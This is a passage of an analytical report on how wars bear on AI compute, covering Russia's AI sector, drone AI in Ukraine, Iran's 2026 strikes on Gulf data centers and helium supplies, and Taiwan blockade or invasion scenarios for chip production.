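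The remaining companies kept releasing models. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank, launched its chatbot GigaChat in April 2023, and Yandex introduced YandexGPT the next month. Both have since used published Chinese work. Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Sberbank trained its 702-billion-parameter GigaChat Ultra from scratch, but the preview it published in November 2025 has much the same design as DeepSeek-V3, released eleven months earlier. Published Chinese work has thus made up for some of what Russia lost, at least for models that follow others.

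Russia ranked 31st of 83 countries in the 2024 Global AI Index, and none of the leading models of late 2026 is Russian. Russia's AI spending is low by global standards despite the government's ambitions, according to Bego (2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House on how military spending could reshape competition in AI.

A rough calculation suggests that the war is not the main reason Yandex has so much less compute than the leading AI developers. Yandex's three supercomputers were equivalent to about 1,200 H100s at the end of 2021. If that had tripled every year until the end of 2025, as the world's compute stock did in 2025, Yandex would have had the equivalent of about 97,000. The five best-supplied developers had about 1.2 million each on average, so even without sanctions Yandex would have had about 8% as much as a typical leader. This assumes that a Russian company at peace would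 have grown with the market. The example of Nebius suggests that Yandex might have grown faster with access to Western money and chips, but it would have needed exceptionally fast growth to close the gap that existed before the war.

Because of the war, Russia very likely lost its chance to be a strong second-tier AI country. The war deprived it of chips and people, and also made investment expensive. Military spending drove up inflation, and the central bank kept its main interest rate at 21% from October 2024 to June 2025. Few private companies would borrow at such rates to build data centers that might not earn money for years.

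### Did military demand advance AI?

The strongest military demand was for drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link. OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75% of the drones the two sides used in 2024. Ukrainian designers responded with image-recognition software that follows a target over the last few hundred meters, when the pilot has lost contact.

In October 2025 OSW judged that this software needed more work before wide deployment. Video from cheap cameras was often too poor for the software to identify and follow a target, and it could not reliably steer the drone to a tank's weak spot. A human still decided whether to strike. In April 2026 Bego likewise described AI as helping pilots lock onto targets and get past jamming, and warned against overstating the drones' autonomy.

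An army under attack buys whatever works soonest, which may not be AI. For a while, controlling drones through fiber-optic cables was much simpler than AI guidance and worked better. Ukraine had tried the cables in 2023 but dropped them in favor of AI guidance. Russia introduced fiber-optic drones in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, which helped it push Ukrainian troops out of its Kursk region. Ukrainian units received their first fiber-optic drones in April 2025.

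Russia and Ukraine have both advanced the use of AI in small, cheap weapons. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia computing module in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets on its own. Ukraine has also gathered an unusual amount of battlefield data. By December 2024, one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Developers can use such footage to train software that recognizes vehicles and soldiers.

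There is no public evidence that any of this improved a general-purpose model. Such models learn mainly from text and code, so battlefield footage would add little. Technology seems to have moved mostly from civilian to military use, with civilian chips and vision software ending up in weapons. Ukraine's government and the phone company Kyivstar chose Google's Gemma as the base for a national language model.

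### Could defense spending spread AI to more countries?

Bego argues that war, or preparing for it, could help a country's AI industry grow. Defense ministries provide AI startups with a first large customer, the startups attract investors and skilled people to one place, and some of their work finds civilian uses. Silicon Valley grew this way through Cold War contracts. Countries at war also gain experience that others lack. Bego gives the example of Israel, where many tech workers have served in the military and whose AI industry ranks seventh in the world by some measures. South Korea, which has stayed ready for war with the North, has worked with its technology companies to build a large arms export industry.

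Venture-backed defense startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. In the EU, venture investment in AI with both civilian and military uses rose by about 80% between 2024 and 2025.

Ukraine's experience supports the argument, at least for applications, because the country became one of the world's leading drone makers within three years. Russia's experience is harder to reconcile with it. Russia had a large military budget, years of battlefield experience and a government that wanted AI, but it still did not approach the frontier. Unlike Russia, Israel and South Korea had open access to American chips, customers and investors, which may explain more of their success than military demand does.

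Bego expects smaller countries to do better in the races to spread AI through the economy and find uses for it than in the race to build the most capable models. This claim is fairly narrow, and Bego calls the paper's conclusions speculative and accepts that the United States and China still lead. The spending figures support that caution. Large American technology companies put more than $300 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, about forty times what those defense startups raised in ten months. Silicon Valley also took decades to grow on military contracts, so any similar effect elsewhere would probably come too late to matter during a war.

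## The 2026 Iran war and its damage to data centers and chip supplies

The war in Ukraine did not damage the leading AI developers' data centers and did little harm to the supply of AI chips. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 posed a greater threat to both. Iran struck commercial data centers in the Gulf, the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran also attacked Qatar's gas industry and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. These actions cut off natural gas and helium that Asian chip makers rely on.

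### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. The zones are on separate sites within 100 kilometers of each other, so that one can fail without stopping the rest. Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026) quotes Mike Chapple, an IT professor at Notre Dame, as saying that Amazon can easily cover for the loss of one data center, but that losing several in a zone could leave too little capacity for the workload.

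On March 1, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon first reported only that "objects" had struck a building at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire, in a notice reproduced in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* cites a Business Insider report that more than an inch of water flooded one building and more than a dozen server racks failed. A large data center can hold thousands of racks, so the loss of power probably stopped far more machines than the explosions did.

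Amazon's repair estimates for its data centers in the UAE and Bahrain kept getting longer. On March 2 it expected to need "at least a day" to restore power and connections, but it soon stopped giving dates, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. By March 3 it was warning customers of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Later that spring it expected repairs to take several months and suspended billing in both regions, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

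On September 15, Amazon told customers in two notices that it could not recover data and resources stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes both notices. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

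The March drone caused only part of the loss in Bahrain. A second zone there failed in April, which took the whole region offline. ICT Business, citing the conflict monitor ACLED, reported that Iranian forces then hit a site in Askar on July 18 and 21 and another in Zallaq on July 24. Amazon's system of zones protects customers against a fire or power failure at one site, but much less against an enemy who can hit one site after another.

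### Why Iran attacked, and whether the sites were military targets

Iranian state television reported that the Revolutionary Guard had struck the data centers to find out what role they played in enemy military and intelligence work. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from Just Security, says it is unclear how bombing a building would reveal this. The Guard also accused Amazon of supporting the US military (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). In July it gave a different reason, retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026).

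RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran targeted the UAE sites deliberately. The drones were accurate enough to hit something as large as a data center, and an Iranian news agency later published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia facilities. Iran could have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life or weaken enemy forces. The last seems least likely, because RUSI thinks Iran almost certainly did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. People in the UAE did lose access to banking and food-delivery apps.

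There is no public evidence that any military used the damaged data centers, but Iran had some reason to suspect it. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and Amazon hosts Maven, the US military's main AI system for analyzing intelligence. However, Pentagon rules require contractors to keep the department's data in the United States or on its bases unless an official approves an exception. According to Just Security, any military use was therefore more likely to involve running AI for urgent operations, because a nearby data center responds faster.

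Under the law of war, a data center is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A commander who is in doubt must treat it as civilian. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target, because each building is judged by how the armed forces use it or plan to use it. Having once trained a model that an army later adopted would not make a data center a target, but running or updating that model for the army would.

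Governments disagree about how to treat buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as military and give no separate weight to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants attackers to count damage to those servers as civilian harm. If the US government used the emergency powers described earlier to order a cloud company to reserve a fifth of a data center's accelerators for military operations, the entire building would become a lawful target under its own reading of the law.

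### How the war cut off helium and gas

Chip makers use helium to cool wafers and equipment and to carry other gases during production, and they have no good substitute for it. Helium is a byproduct of natural gas processing. On March 2, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest helium production complex. The figures below come from Kara (2026), *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*.

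| Measure | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Share of world helium supply lost | 30–38% |
| Chip makers' share of world helium use | about 24% |
| Share of South Korea's helium imports that came from Qatar | 64.7% |
| Emergency stocks at East Asian fabs | 60–90 days |
| Time liquid helium keeps in a shipping container | 40–60 days |
| Time to restore full output in Qatar | 3–5 years |

Liquid helium can't be stored for long because it boils at about −269°C. Heat slowly leaks into even the best-insulated container, the pressure rises, and a safety valve eventually lets the gas escape. A fab therefore can't stockpile liquid helium for years the way the United States stored rubber in 1941. Kara also attributes losses to ships having to sail around Africa, but that can't explain the shortage of Qatari helium in Asia, because a ship from Qatar to South Korea has to pass through Hormuz and then heads east.

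The gas itself mattered most to Taiwan, which generates more than 40% of its electricity from gas and had been buying roughly 30% of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar. Qatari gas therefore produced roughly an eighth of Taiwan's electricity, assuming power plants used each supplier's gas in proportion to its share of imports. Taiwan could bid for cargoes from Australia or the United States instead, at a higher price, but a blockade of the island would stop gas from every supplier.

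### The forecasts of spring 2026

Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect*, a March newsletter from the research firm TechInsights, expected the helium shortage to have almost no effect on chip sales. Hutcheson reviewed nine earlier supply disasters, including one that knocked out half the world's capacity for a packaging material. In the year after these disasters, chip sales were on average slightly above their five-year trend. This is useful evidence about how well chip companies find new suppliers. However, the trend is an average centered on each month, so it includes later sales. A slump that lasted for years would have lowered the trend too, making the slump look smaller than it was.

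Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in April, with more caution about a long war. Oxford Economics expected the biggest chip makers to draw on reserves, recycle helium and outbid other industries. Kara's figures support the last point. Even if the world lost 38% of its helium, it would still produce about 2.6 times as much as chip makers normally use, though chip makers would have to take it from other buyers and get it into containers in time.

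Kara disagreed in June, after the fabs' emergency stocks had almost run out, and predicted that chip makers would have to ration helium over the next 90 days. But Kara also expected AI server chips to get helium first, with consumer electronics and hard drives bearing most of the shortage, so the disagreement is mainly about high-bandwidth memory. A helium shortage in South Korea could delay finished accelerators even if TSMC had plenty of helium. Kara expected this to cause a shortage of accelerators within 3 to 12 months.

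Oxford Economics was right that the AI investment boom would survive. In September, Haranas reported that Amazon had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure. A collapse also looks unlikely given Epoch AI's forecast that the whole industry will spend nearly $1 trillion a year.

Investment is only indirect evidence about chip output, since companies can budget for chips that arrive late. Epoch AI's recent sales data show no clear slowdown either, although quarterly figures could miss a shortage that began in the summer. The head of a company that resells AWS services told Haranas that computing capacity was scarce, but AI companies had been short of chips before the war too. The less alarming forecasts look more accurate so far, but Kara's prediction about accelerators runs until June 2027, and Qatar is unlikely to be back at full output by then.

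### What became of the Gulf's AI projects

The Gulf states had planned to become a major center for AI computing outside the United States and China. Their largest project is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi led by the Emirati company G42. Its first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, was meant for OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the Iranian armed forces released a video in April threatening the site, and two people confirmed that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

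| Project | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | Due by the end of the year |
| Rest of the five-gigawatt campus | Likely to be spread across the UAE |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia, more than six gigawatts | Raising a first $2.5 billion |
| Microsoft's Saudi cloud region | Due to open in November |
| Amazon in Saudi Arabia, up to 50 megawatts | Planned by 2028 |
| Brookfield and Qatar, $20 billion | Investor confirmed it would go ahead |

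Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported the Saudi plans in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Soliman (2026) described the Qatari project in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, which argued in May that Iran had failed to scare investors off. Gulf governments invest for decades, have cheap energy and are close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A data round trip between the Gulf and South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast.

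The speed advantage seems overstated for AI, because an extra tenth of a second matters little when a model takes ten seconds to answer. The point about money is stronger. In July, Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals. Fattah and colleagues found that local investors were undeterred but foreign investors were divided.

American technology companies are the more doubtful part of the plan. OpenAI had not signed a lease in Abu Dhabi by September, more than a year after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. It has continued other business there, signing four agreements in early November that cover energy, investment and government services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi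 partnerships across energy, government, investment*). But OpenAI had also pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, so the war may not explain the missing lease.

The war changed where and how the UAE plans to build. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising it, The Straits Times reported. Officials now favor a network of sites over a single 10-square-mile campus, with some sites underground and military data possibly stored inside mountains. The first phase will stay where it is, with added protection. The new designs also include interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. G42 responded that work was proceeding as planned and that it continually reviews the details. Spreading chips across sites suits inference better than training, because chips training the same model must constantly exchange data.

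A company that sells blast-proof panels estimates that walls and other physical protection add 5–7% to the cost of a data center. For Stargate UAE that would be $1.5–2.1 billion, or less if the percentage applies only to the buildings and not the chips inside. Air defenses would cost extra. Owners can't rely on ordinary commercial property insurance instead, because it excludes war damage, which requires separate cover.

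### How far the lessons carry over to a great-power war

Defenders of the Gulf had good air defenses and a fairly weak opponent. By May 6, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones got through, according to figures Soliman cites. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is feasible, but stopping 95% of drones might not be enough to protect a single valuable building. If each drone independently has a 5% chance of getting through and hitting its target, 20 drones have a 64% chance of scoring at least one hit, and 60 have a 95% chance. At a commonly cited price of $20,000 to $50,000 each, 60 drones would cost $1.2–3 million. This illustrative estimate assumes that the defenders never run out of interceptors, but they might well run out in a war with China.

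But distance would make most AI compute harder for China to hit than the Gulf data centers were for Iran. The UAE and Bahrain are within a few hundred kilometers of Iran, while most AI compute is in the United States, thousands of kilometers beyond the range of such drones launched from China. To damage it, China would need long-range missiles, cyberattacks or saboteurs inside the United States. The Gulf strikes are therefore better evidence about data centers in Japan or South Korea than about American ones.

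Amazon's customers could also move because almost all of its other 37 regions were unaffected. A developer could copy a model's weights to another country just as easily, but it would still need a cluster to run them on, and nobody keeps one the size of Colossus 2 idle.

Replacement equipment would also be harder to find in a war over Taiwan. Throughout the Iran war, Amazon could order new servers from Taiwanese manufacturers that were working normally, yet after six months it still had not restored either region. In a Taiwan war, fighting that destroyed accelerators could also stop the production of new ones, and every data center hit would then shrink the compute stock. The helium shortage was easier to manage because other countries still produced the gas and chip makers could outbid other users for it, whereas there would be no comparable second source for TSMC's most advanced chips.

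## What a blockade or invasion of Taiwan would take away

How much AI hardware the world would lose in a conflict over Taiwan depends on what China does, because a customs inspection, a blockade and an invasion would affect the fabs differently.

### Taiwan's share of AI hardware

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips run from about 60% to 97%, mainly because they count different things. Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives Taiwan 62% of 2024 production capacity for the most advanced logic chips (processors rather than memory), a total that presumably includes Samsung's and Intel's lines for phone and PC processors. Taiwan's share of AI chips alone is higher. DW reports that TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips are physically made in Taiwan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent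 has given a figure of 97% for "high-end chips", which the New York Times reporter Mickle says is slightly too high in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

Production is also concentrated within Taiwan. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Newer AI chips use a more advanced process, so the critical plants change over time.

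TSMC has roughly 90% of advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore, writes that more than 90% of Taiwan's advanced packaging and leading-edge production remains on the island. Packaging is why the new fabs in Arizona don't yet give the United States its own supply of AI chips. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive went to Phoenix to celebrate the company's first American-made AI chip, which still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

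It is harder to tell how much server assembly takes place in Taiwan. Business Sweden's *Taiwan’s Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm* credits Taiwan with more than 90% of AI servers, but this almost certainly includes Taiwanese companies' plants abroad. Foxconn, Wistron and others are building up server production in Texas. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to keep high-value server work despite overseas shifts* (2026) expects production of the circuit boards that carry the accelerators to stay in Taiwan. *Taiwan AI server supply chain expands China footprint* (Lee, 2026) reports that the suppliers are also investing in mainland China, mostly in components. A war would also cut American buyers off from those factories.

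### A customs quarantine

In a quarantine, China would announce that its customs rules apply to Taiwan and send its coast guard to inspect ships. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), an event at a Washington think tank, that a blockade is legally an act of war but a quarantine is not. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it could present almost any action as law enforcement. Swift mentioned a supposed violation of Chinese law on making or exporting chips as one possible pretext.

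China could inspect Taiwan's exports without stopping any, or it could hold up AI hardware while letting most other trade continue. Accelerators mostly leave Taiwan by air, and Bloomberg Economics thinks China might require airlines to declare their cargo or land in China first. Nvidia could hardly send its best chips through a Chinese airport, and American export rules would probably forbid it.

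Taiwan would run short of energy if shipping companies stayed away. *Lights Out?*, CSIS's blockade study (Cancian, 2025), opens with a scenario in which China's coast guard boards and seizes several ships, and commercial traffic to Taiwan then stops. A separate tabletop exercise, described in the Taipei Times (2025), found that reducing gas imports to a trickle would halve the capacity of Taiwan's grid. The government would then have to choose between powering civilian services and powering factories such as TSMC's. The analysts Singleton and Montgomery, quoted by Fox News, estimate that this would take only weeks.

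The fabs would survive a quarantine undamaged, and some could probably keep running. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so half the normal supply would be enough to power its fabs if the government put chipmaking ahead of homes and offices, though that would be hard to sustain.

A quarantine might not last long. In the CSIS games, Taiwan's armed forces could defeat an effort that relied only on China's coast guard and other nonmilitary ships. China would then have to give up or use its navy.

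### A full blockade

In a full blockade, the Chinese military would stop ships and planes in both directions. Taiwan could not export chips or import fuel, chemicals or blank wafers. Cancian and colleagues ran 26 war games of such a crisis, set in 2028. For each simulated week, up to 20 weeks, they worked out which ships got through and how much electricity Taiwan could generate. The energy figures below come from their study, and the helium figure is Kara's estimate for East Asian fabs in general.

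| Stock | How long it lasts without imports |
| --- | --- |
| Natural gas | about 10 days |
| Coal | 7 weeks |
| Helium at the fabs | 60–90 days |
| Oil | 20 weeks |

If no shipments reached Taiwan, electricity production would fall to 20% of normal by week 9, with the gas and coal both gone. That is enough only for emergency services, so the fabs would have stopped by then, probably weeks earlier. With larger fuel stocks and other preparations, Taiwan would still have about 80% of its electricity in week 8. If it instead moved further from coal and nuclear power toward gas, it would have 20% that week.

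The outcome also depends on whether the United States fights. In war games, when Taiwan faced Chinese submarines and mines alone, it lost 40% of inbound ships. In one game with American convoys and limited fighting, Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of normal but recovered fully by week 20. The United States and Taiwan lost more than a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft in that game.

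Chip exports might recover sooner than other trade because accelerators are light. Ten million accelerators, roughly a year's world output, would weigh 30,000 tons, assuming 3 kilograms each with some packaging. Large cargo planes could carry that in about 300 flights, so a small airlift could take out all the accelerators Taiwan could still make. Getting fuel and materials in would be harder. CSIS judges that an airlift could bring in only a small part of what the island needs.

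The fabs would probably survive a blockade if China didn't attack the island itself. Bloomberg Economics expects that idle fabs could take months to resume exports. But the fighting could spread. Two of the five CSIS games in which players were free to escalate ended with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

Estimates differ on how long the rest of the world could manage on chips already delivered. Bloomberg Economics says inventories would run out within weeks. A 2022 industry study that Mickle obtained found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough for several months. AI developers would also have chips waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's figures put these at between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting chips that had been sold but were not yet running. Installing them would have raised the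 working stock by 25–67% even if Taiwan had shipped nothing more. This estimate assumes that the chips had already left Taiwan and that buyers could get the other parts they needed, so the true increase would be smaller. Even so, AI developers might not feel a blockade of two or three months until after it had ended.

### An invasion

An invasion would include a blockade, because China would want to keep out reinforcements. Exports would stop on the first day, and fuel stocks would matter less than in a blockade alone because China could bomb the power grid. Bloomberg Economics expects the war to open with cyberattacks, the cutting of undersea cables, and missile strikes on Taiwan and possibly on nearby American bases.

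The fabs would be in danger even if China tried to spare them. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas. Much of the chip industry is in Hsinchu, next to beaches that Mickle describes as the best place on the island for an amphibious landing. A fab also needs constant power and filtered air, and losing either can ruin unfinished wafers, and perhaps some equipment, without a direct hit. Engineers might refuse to come to work during a siege.

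China could well lose. In an earlier series of 24 invasion games at CSIS, published in 2023, the landing failed in most scenarios where the United States fought, though both sides suffered very heavy losses. An American victory might not save the fabs, because Taiwan would be the battlefield either way. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war of a few months is plausible. TSMC might be exporting again within months after a blockade of that length, but after an invasion it might have to replace machines that take years to order and install.

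### Estimates of the economic loss

The losses in the table are shares of GDP. The Bloomberg figures are for the first year.

| Scenario | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blockade lasting a year (Bloomberg Economics) | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| US–China war (Bloomberg Economics) | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% |
| No chips from Taiwan (McKinsey) | | 11% | 16% | |

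Bloomberg Economics adds up the damage from missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. For chips, it assumes that an industry's output falls by the same percentage as its chip supply, as if every chip were essential to the product. In a blockade, production of phones and similar electronics falls by 60%, and production of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, and the losses outside China rise to 75% and 65%. All trade between the United States and China also ends. The 40% for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars, not a result of the model.

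Mickle reported on the McKinsey study in February 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned it in 2022 and has kept it confidential. McKinsey estimated that if companies could get no chips from Taiwan, the United States would lose $2.5 trillion and China $2.8 trillion. Those amounts match the percentages if McKinsey used roughly the GDP of 2021, but nobody outside the industry can check the rest of the method.

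Oddly, McKinsey's estimate of the loss from missing chips alone is larger than Bloomberg's estimate for a whole war, perhaps because McKinsey assumed that a shortage of Taiwanese chips would shut down more production. Bloomberg's estimate also depends on how much production stops, and would rise to more than 15% of world GDP if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely. In 2023, Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, put the global cost of a halt at TSMC at $600 billion to $1 trillion a year, no more than a tenth of Bloomberg's figure for a war.

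None of these estimates measures the loss of AI. Bloomberg's 60% cut in advanced electronics understates the loss of accelerators, about 90% of which depend on Taiwan. Bloomberg also warns that American stock prices and investment rely heavily on optimism about AI, so a crash could push the US loss above 6.6%.

### Which country would lose more AI compute

The United States has far more compute than China. If Epoch AI's shares by location apply to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 14.4 million were in the United States and 2 million in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

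American developers would at first have few sources of new chips outside Taiwan. TrendForce, quoted by Tung, estimates Samsung's share of the world's advanced production capacity at the end of 2025 at 21% and Intel's at 10%. Samsung has orders for some AI accelerators, including Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. Tesla has signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung, whose new factory in Texas will make the chips. By early 2026, Intel had an investment from Nvidia and serious interest from Apple, but no large orders yet. Samsung's and Intel's factories mostly make other products, and adapting a design made for TSMC to work in them would take months.

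South Korea would probably keep supplying high-bandwidth memory to the American side, but few places would be left to package it. In a war, South Korea might not even be able to ship the memory. Bloomberg assumes that a war would damage shipping through Korean and Japanese ports.

China makes some accelerators at home. Bloomberg News reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026. On paper, each has about 80% of the computing power of an H100, so 600,000 would equal about half a million H100s. Chips from other Chinese designers might double that total. SMIC, China's leading chip maker, produces Huawei's processors on older lithography machines because it can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet ones. A Taiwanese research institute forecasts that China will have only 1% of world capacity at six nanometers and below in 2029, but that excludes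 the seven-nanometer process SMIC uses for Huawei.

A cutoff would hurt China's supply too. The Nvidia chips China buys, legally or through smugglers, come from Taiwan. CNAS's central estimate was that smugglers brought in 140,000 AI chips in 2024. SMIC depends on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and in a war it would lose spare parts and service for them. Huawei appears to have relied on Korean memory that it stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024. Chinese companies would probably also lose access to the accelerators they rent abroad.

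The next table shows the estimated effect of a one-year cutoff starting at the end of 2025. The estimates assume that nobody attacks data centers, that SMIC keeps working, and that compute in both countries would otherwise have tripled. All amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips at the start | 14.4 | 2 |
| Added from other sources during the year | 0–1 | 0.5–1 |
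| Chips after one year | 14.4–15.4 | 2.5–3 |
| Chips after one year of peace | 43 | 6 |
| Share of the peacetime level kept | 33–36% | 42–50% |

By this estimate, the United States would lose more compute than China, both in absolute terms and relative to what it would have had in peacetime. China's peacetime stock might well have grown more slowly than assumed, in which case its relative loss would be even smaller. This is the argument that a cutoff favors China. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* adds that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on making advanced chips at foreign fabs, including TSMC. Chinese companies that had already left TSMC would lose even less in a cutoff.

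The argument that the United States would stay ahead of China rests on the compute it already has. After a year without Taiwan, it would still have five or six times as much as China. If it then added nothing and Chinese output doubled every year, starting at between 0.5 and 1 million, China would need four to five years to catch up. China would have to achieve that growth without foreign machines, and the United States and its allies would be rebuilding in the meantime.

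A short cutoff would therefore leave the American lead mostly intact. In a long one, the lead would depend on whether SMIC could expand without imported equipment and how soon the American side could package accelerators outside Taiwan. Successful attacks on American data centers would also reduce the lead. But the ratio of chips overstates the American advantage in AI itself. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the American lead in models as a matter of months, despite a sevenfold difference in compute.

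### Whether China could run captured fabs

A Chinese army that captured TSMC's fabs intact would probably not be able to make advanced chips in them for long. The fabs rely on foreign suppliers for machines, parts, software and chemicals. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the fabs inoperable for this reason. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines remotely. Nobody has tested this in a war, and it might not work if the Chinese army had cut Taiwan's communications cables. Some engineers would also flee or refuse to cooperate.

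China would have some advantages that most invaders would lack. Its own companies design accelerators, and TSMC made processors that ended up in Huawei's products until 2024, when it stopped shipping to the customer involved. Some of SMIC's engineers have worked in Taiwan. China might therefore restart older production lines, though parts would wear out and be hard to replace.

China would fare better if Taiwan gave in without a war, for example during a quarantine. The fabs, their staff and the research center where TSMC develops its next processes would then be intact. China could gain control of most of the world's advanced chip production, at least until equipment began to fail. Bloomberg Economics notes that even after a peaceful unification, Washington might extend its export controls to the island. Taiwan's surrender could shift the compute balance further toward China than an invasion,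 which would probably leave neither side with working fabs in Taiwan.

### Does dependence on Taiwan's chips prevent war?

Many Taiwanese think their chip industry protects them, an idea known as the silicon shield. Fortune (2026) names former President Tsai Ing-wen among those who believe it deters a Chinese attack. China would suffer if the chips stopped, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island. The economic estimates support the point about China, which loses more than the United States in every row of the table. Most of the damage to China in a blockade comes from the loss of chips, many of them ordinary ones for phones, cars and appliances.

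American chip executives made the same argument at a White House briefing in the fall of 2021, asking why China would damage its own economy. A few months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told them the invasion showed that governments would accept such losses. The Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that chips have much influence on Beijing. China wanted unification long before AI mattered, and a government that hoped to seize TSMC's capacity would not be steering its own companies away from TSMC.

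Others fear that the dependence makes war more likely. The technology newsletter Stratechery points out that Chinese missiles could easily destroy the Taiwanese part of AI's supply chain without an invasion. If Chinese leaders believed that AI was about to give the United States a decisive military advantage, they would have a reason to strike the fabs. The compute estimates above suggest that a strike would do little to remove an advantage the United States already had, because the installed chips would keep running. A strike would make more sense if the advantage depended on several more years of chip deliveries.

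Goldstein (2026) argues in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that TSMC's investments in Arizona give Americans a larger economic interest in Taiwan and could pull them into a war with a nuclear power. But the investments could just as easily have the opposite effect, because fabs in Arizona make the United States less dependent on the island. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity impossible, and its economy ministry expects 85% of TSMC's advanced capacity to be in Taiwan in 2030.

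Taiwan's "silicon shield" probably gives Beijing some reason to hesitate, but that reason weakens as Chinese AI companies stop using TSMC, while American AI will still depend on Taiwan. This is worse for deterrence than the mutual dependence of a few years ago, because China can threaten the American supply of AI chips while putting less of its own at risk.

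## How quickly chip production could be redirected or rebuilt

If a war cut off Taiwan, the United States could try to get AI chips by taking over production lines that serve other customers, which takes about half a year. It could also move chip designs to Samsung's or Intel's factories, which takes about two years, or build new fabs, which takes three to five. Taking over production lines works best while Taiwan's fabs are still running, so a government that expected a war would gain most by doing it before the fighting started.

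### From phones to AI chips

TSMC makes phone processors and AI chips on the same machines, so it can switch a line from one to the other by changing only the masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use to print each layer of a chip. Each design needs its own set of masks, but a chip already in production has a set, so the fab may need only a few copies.

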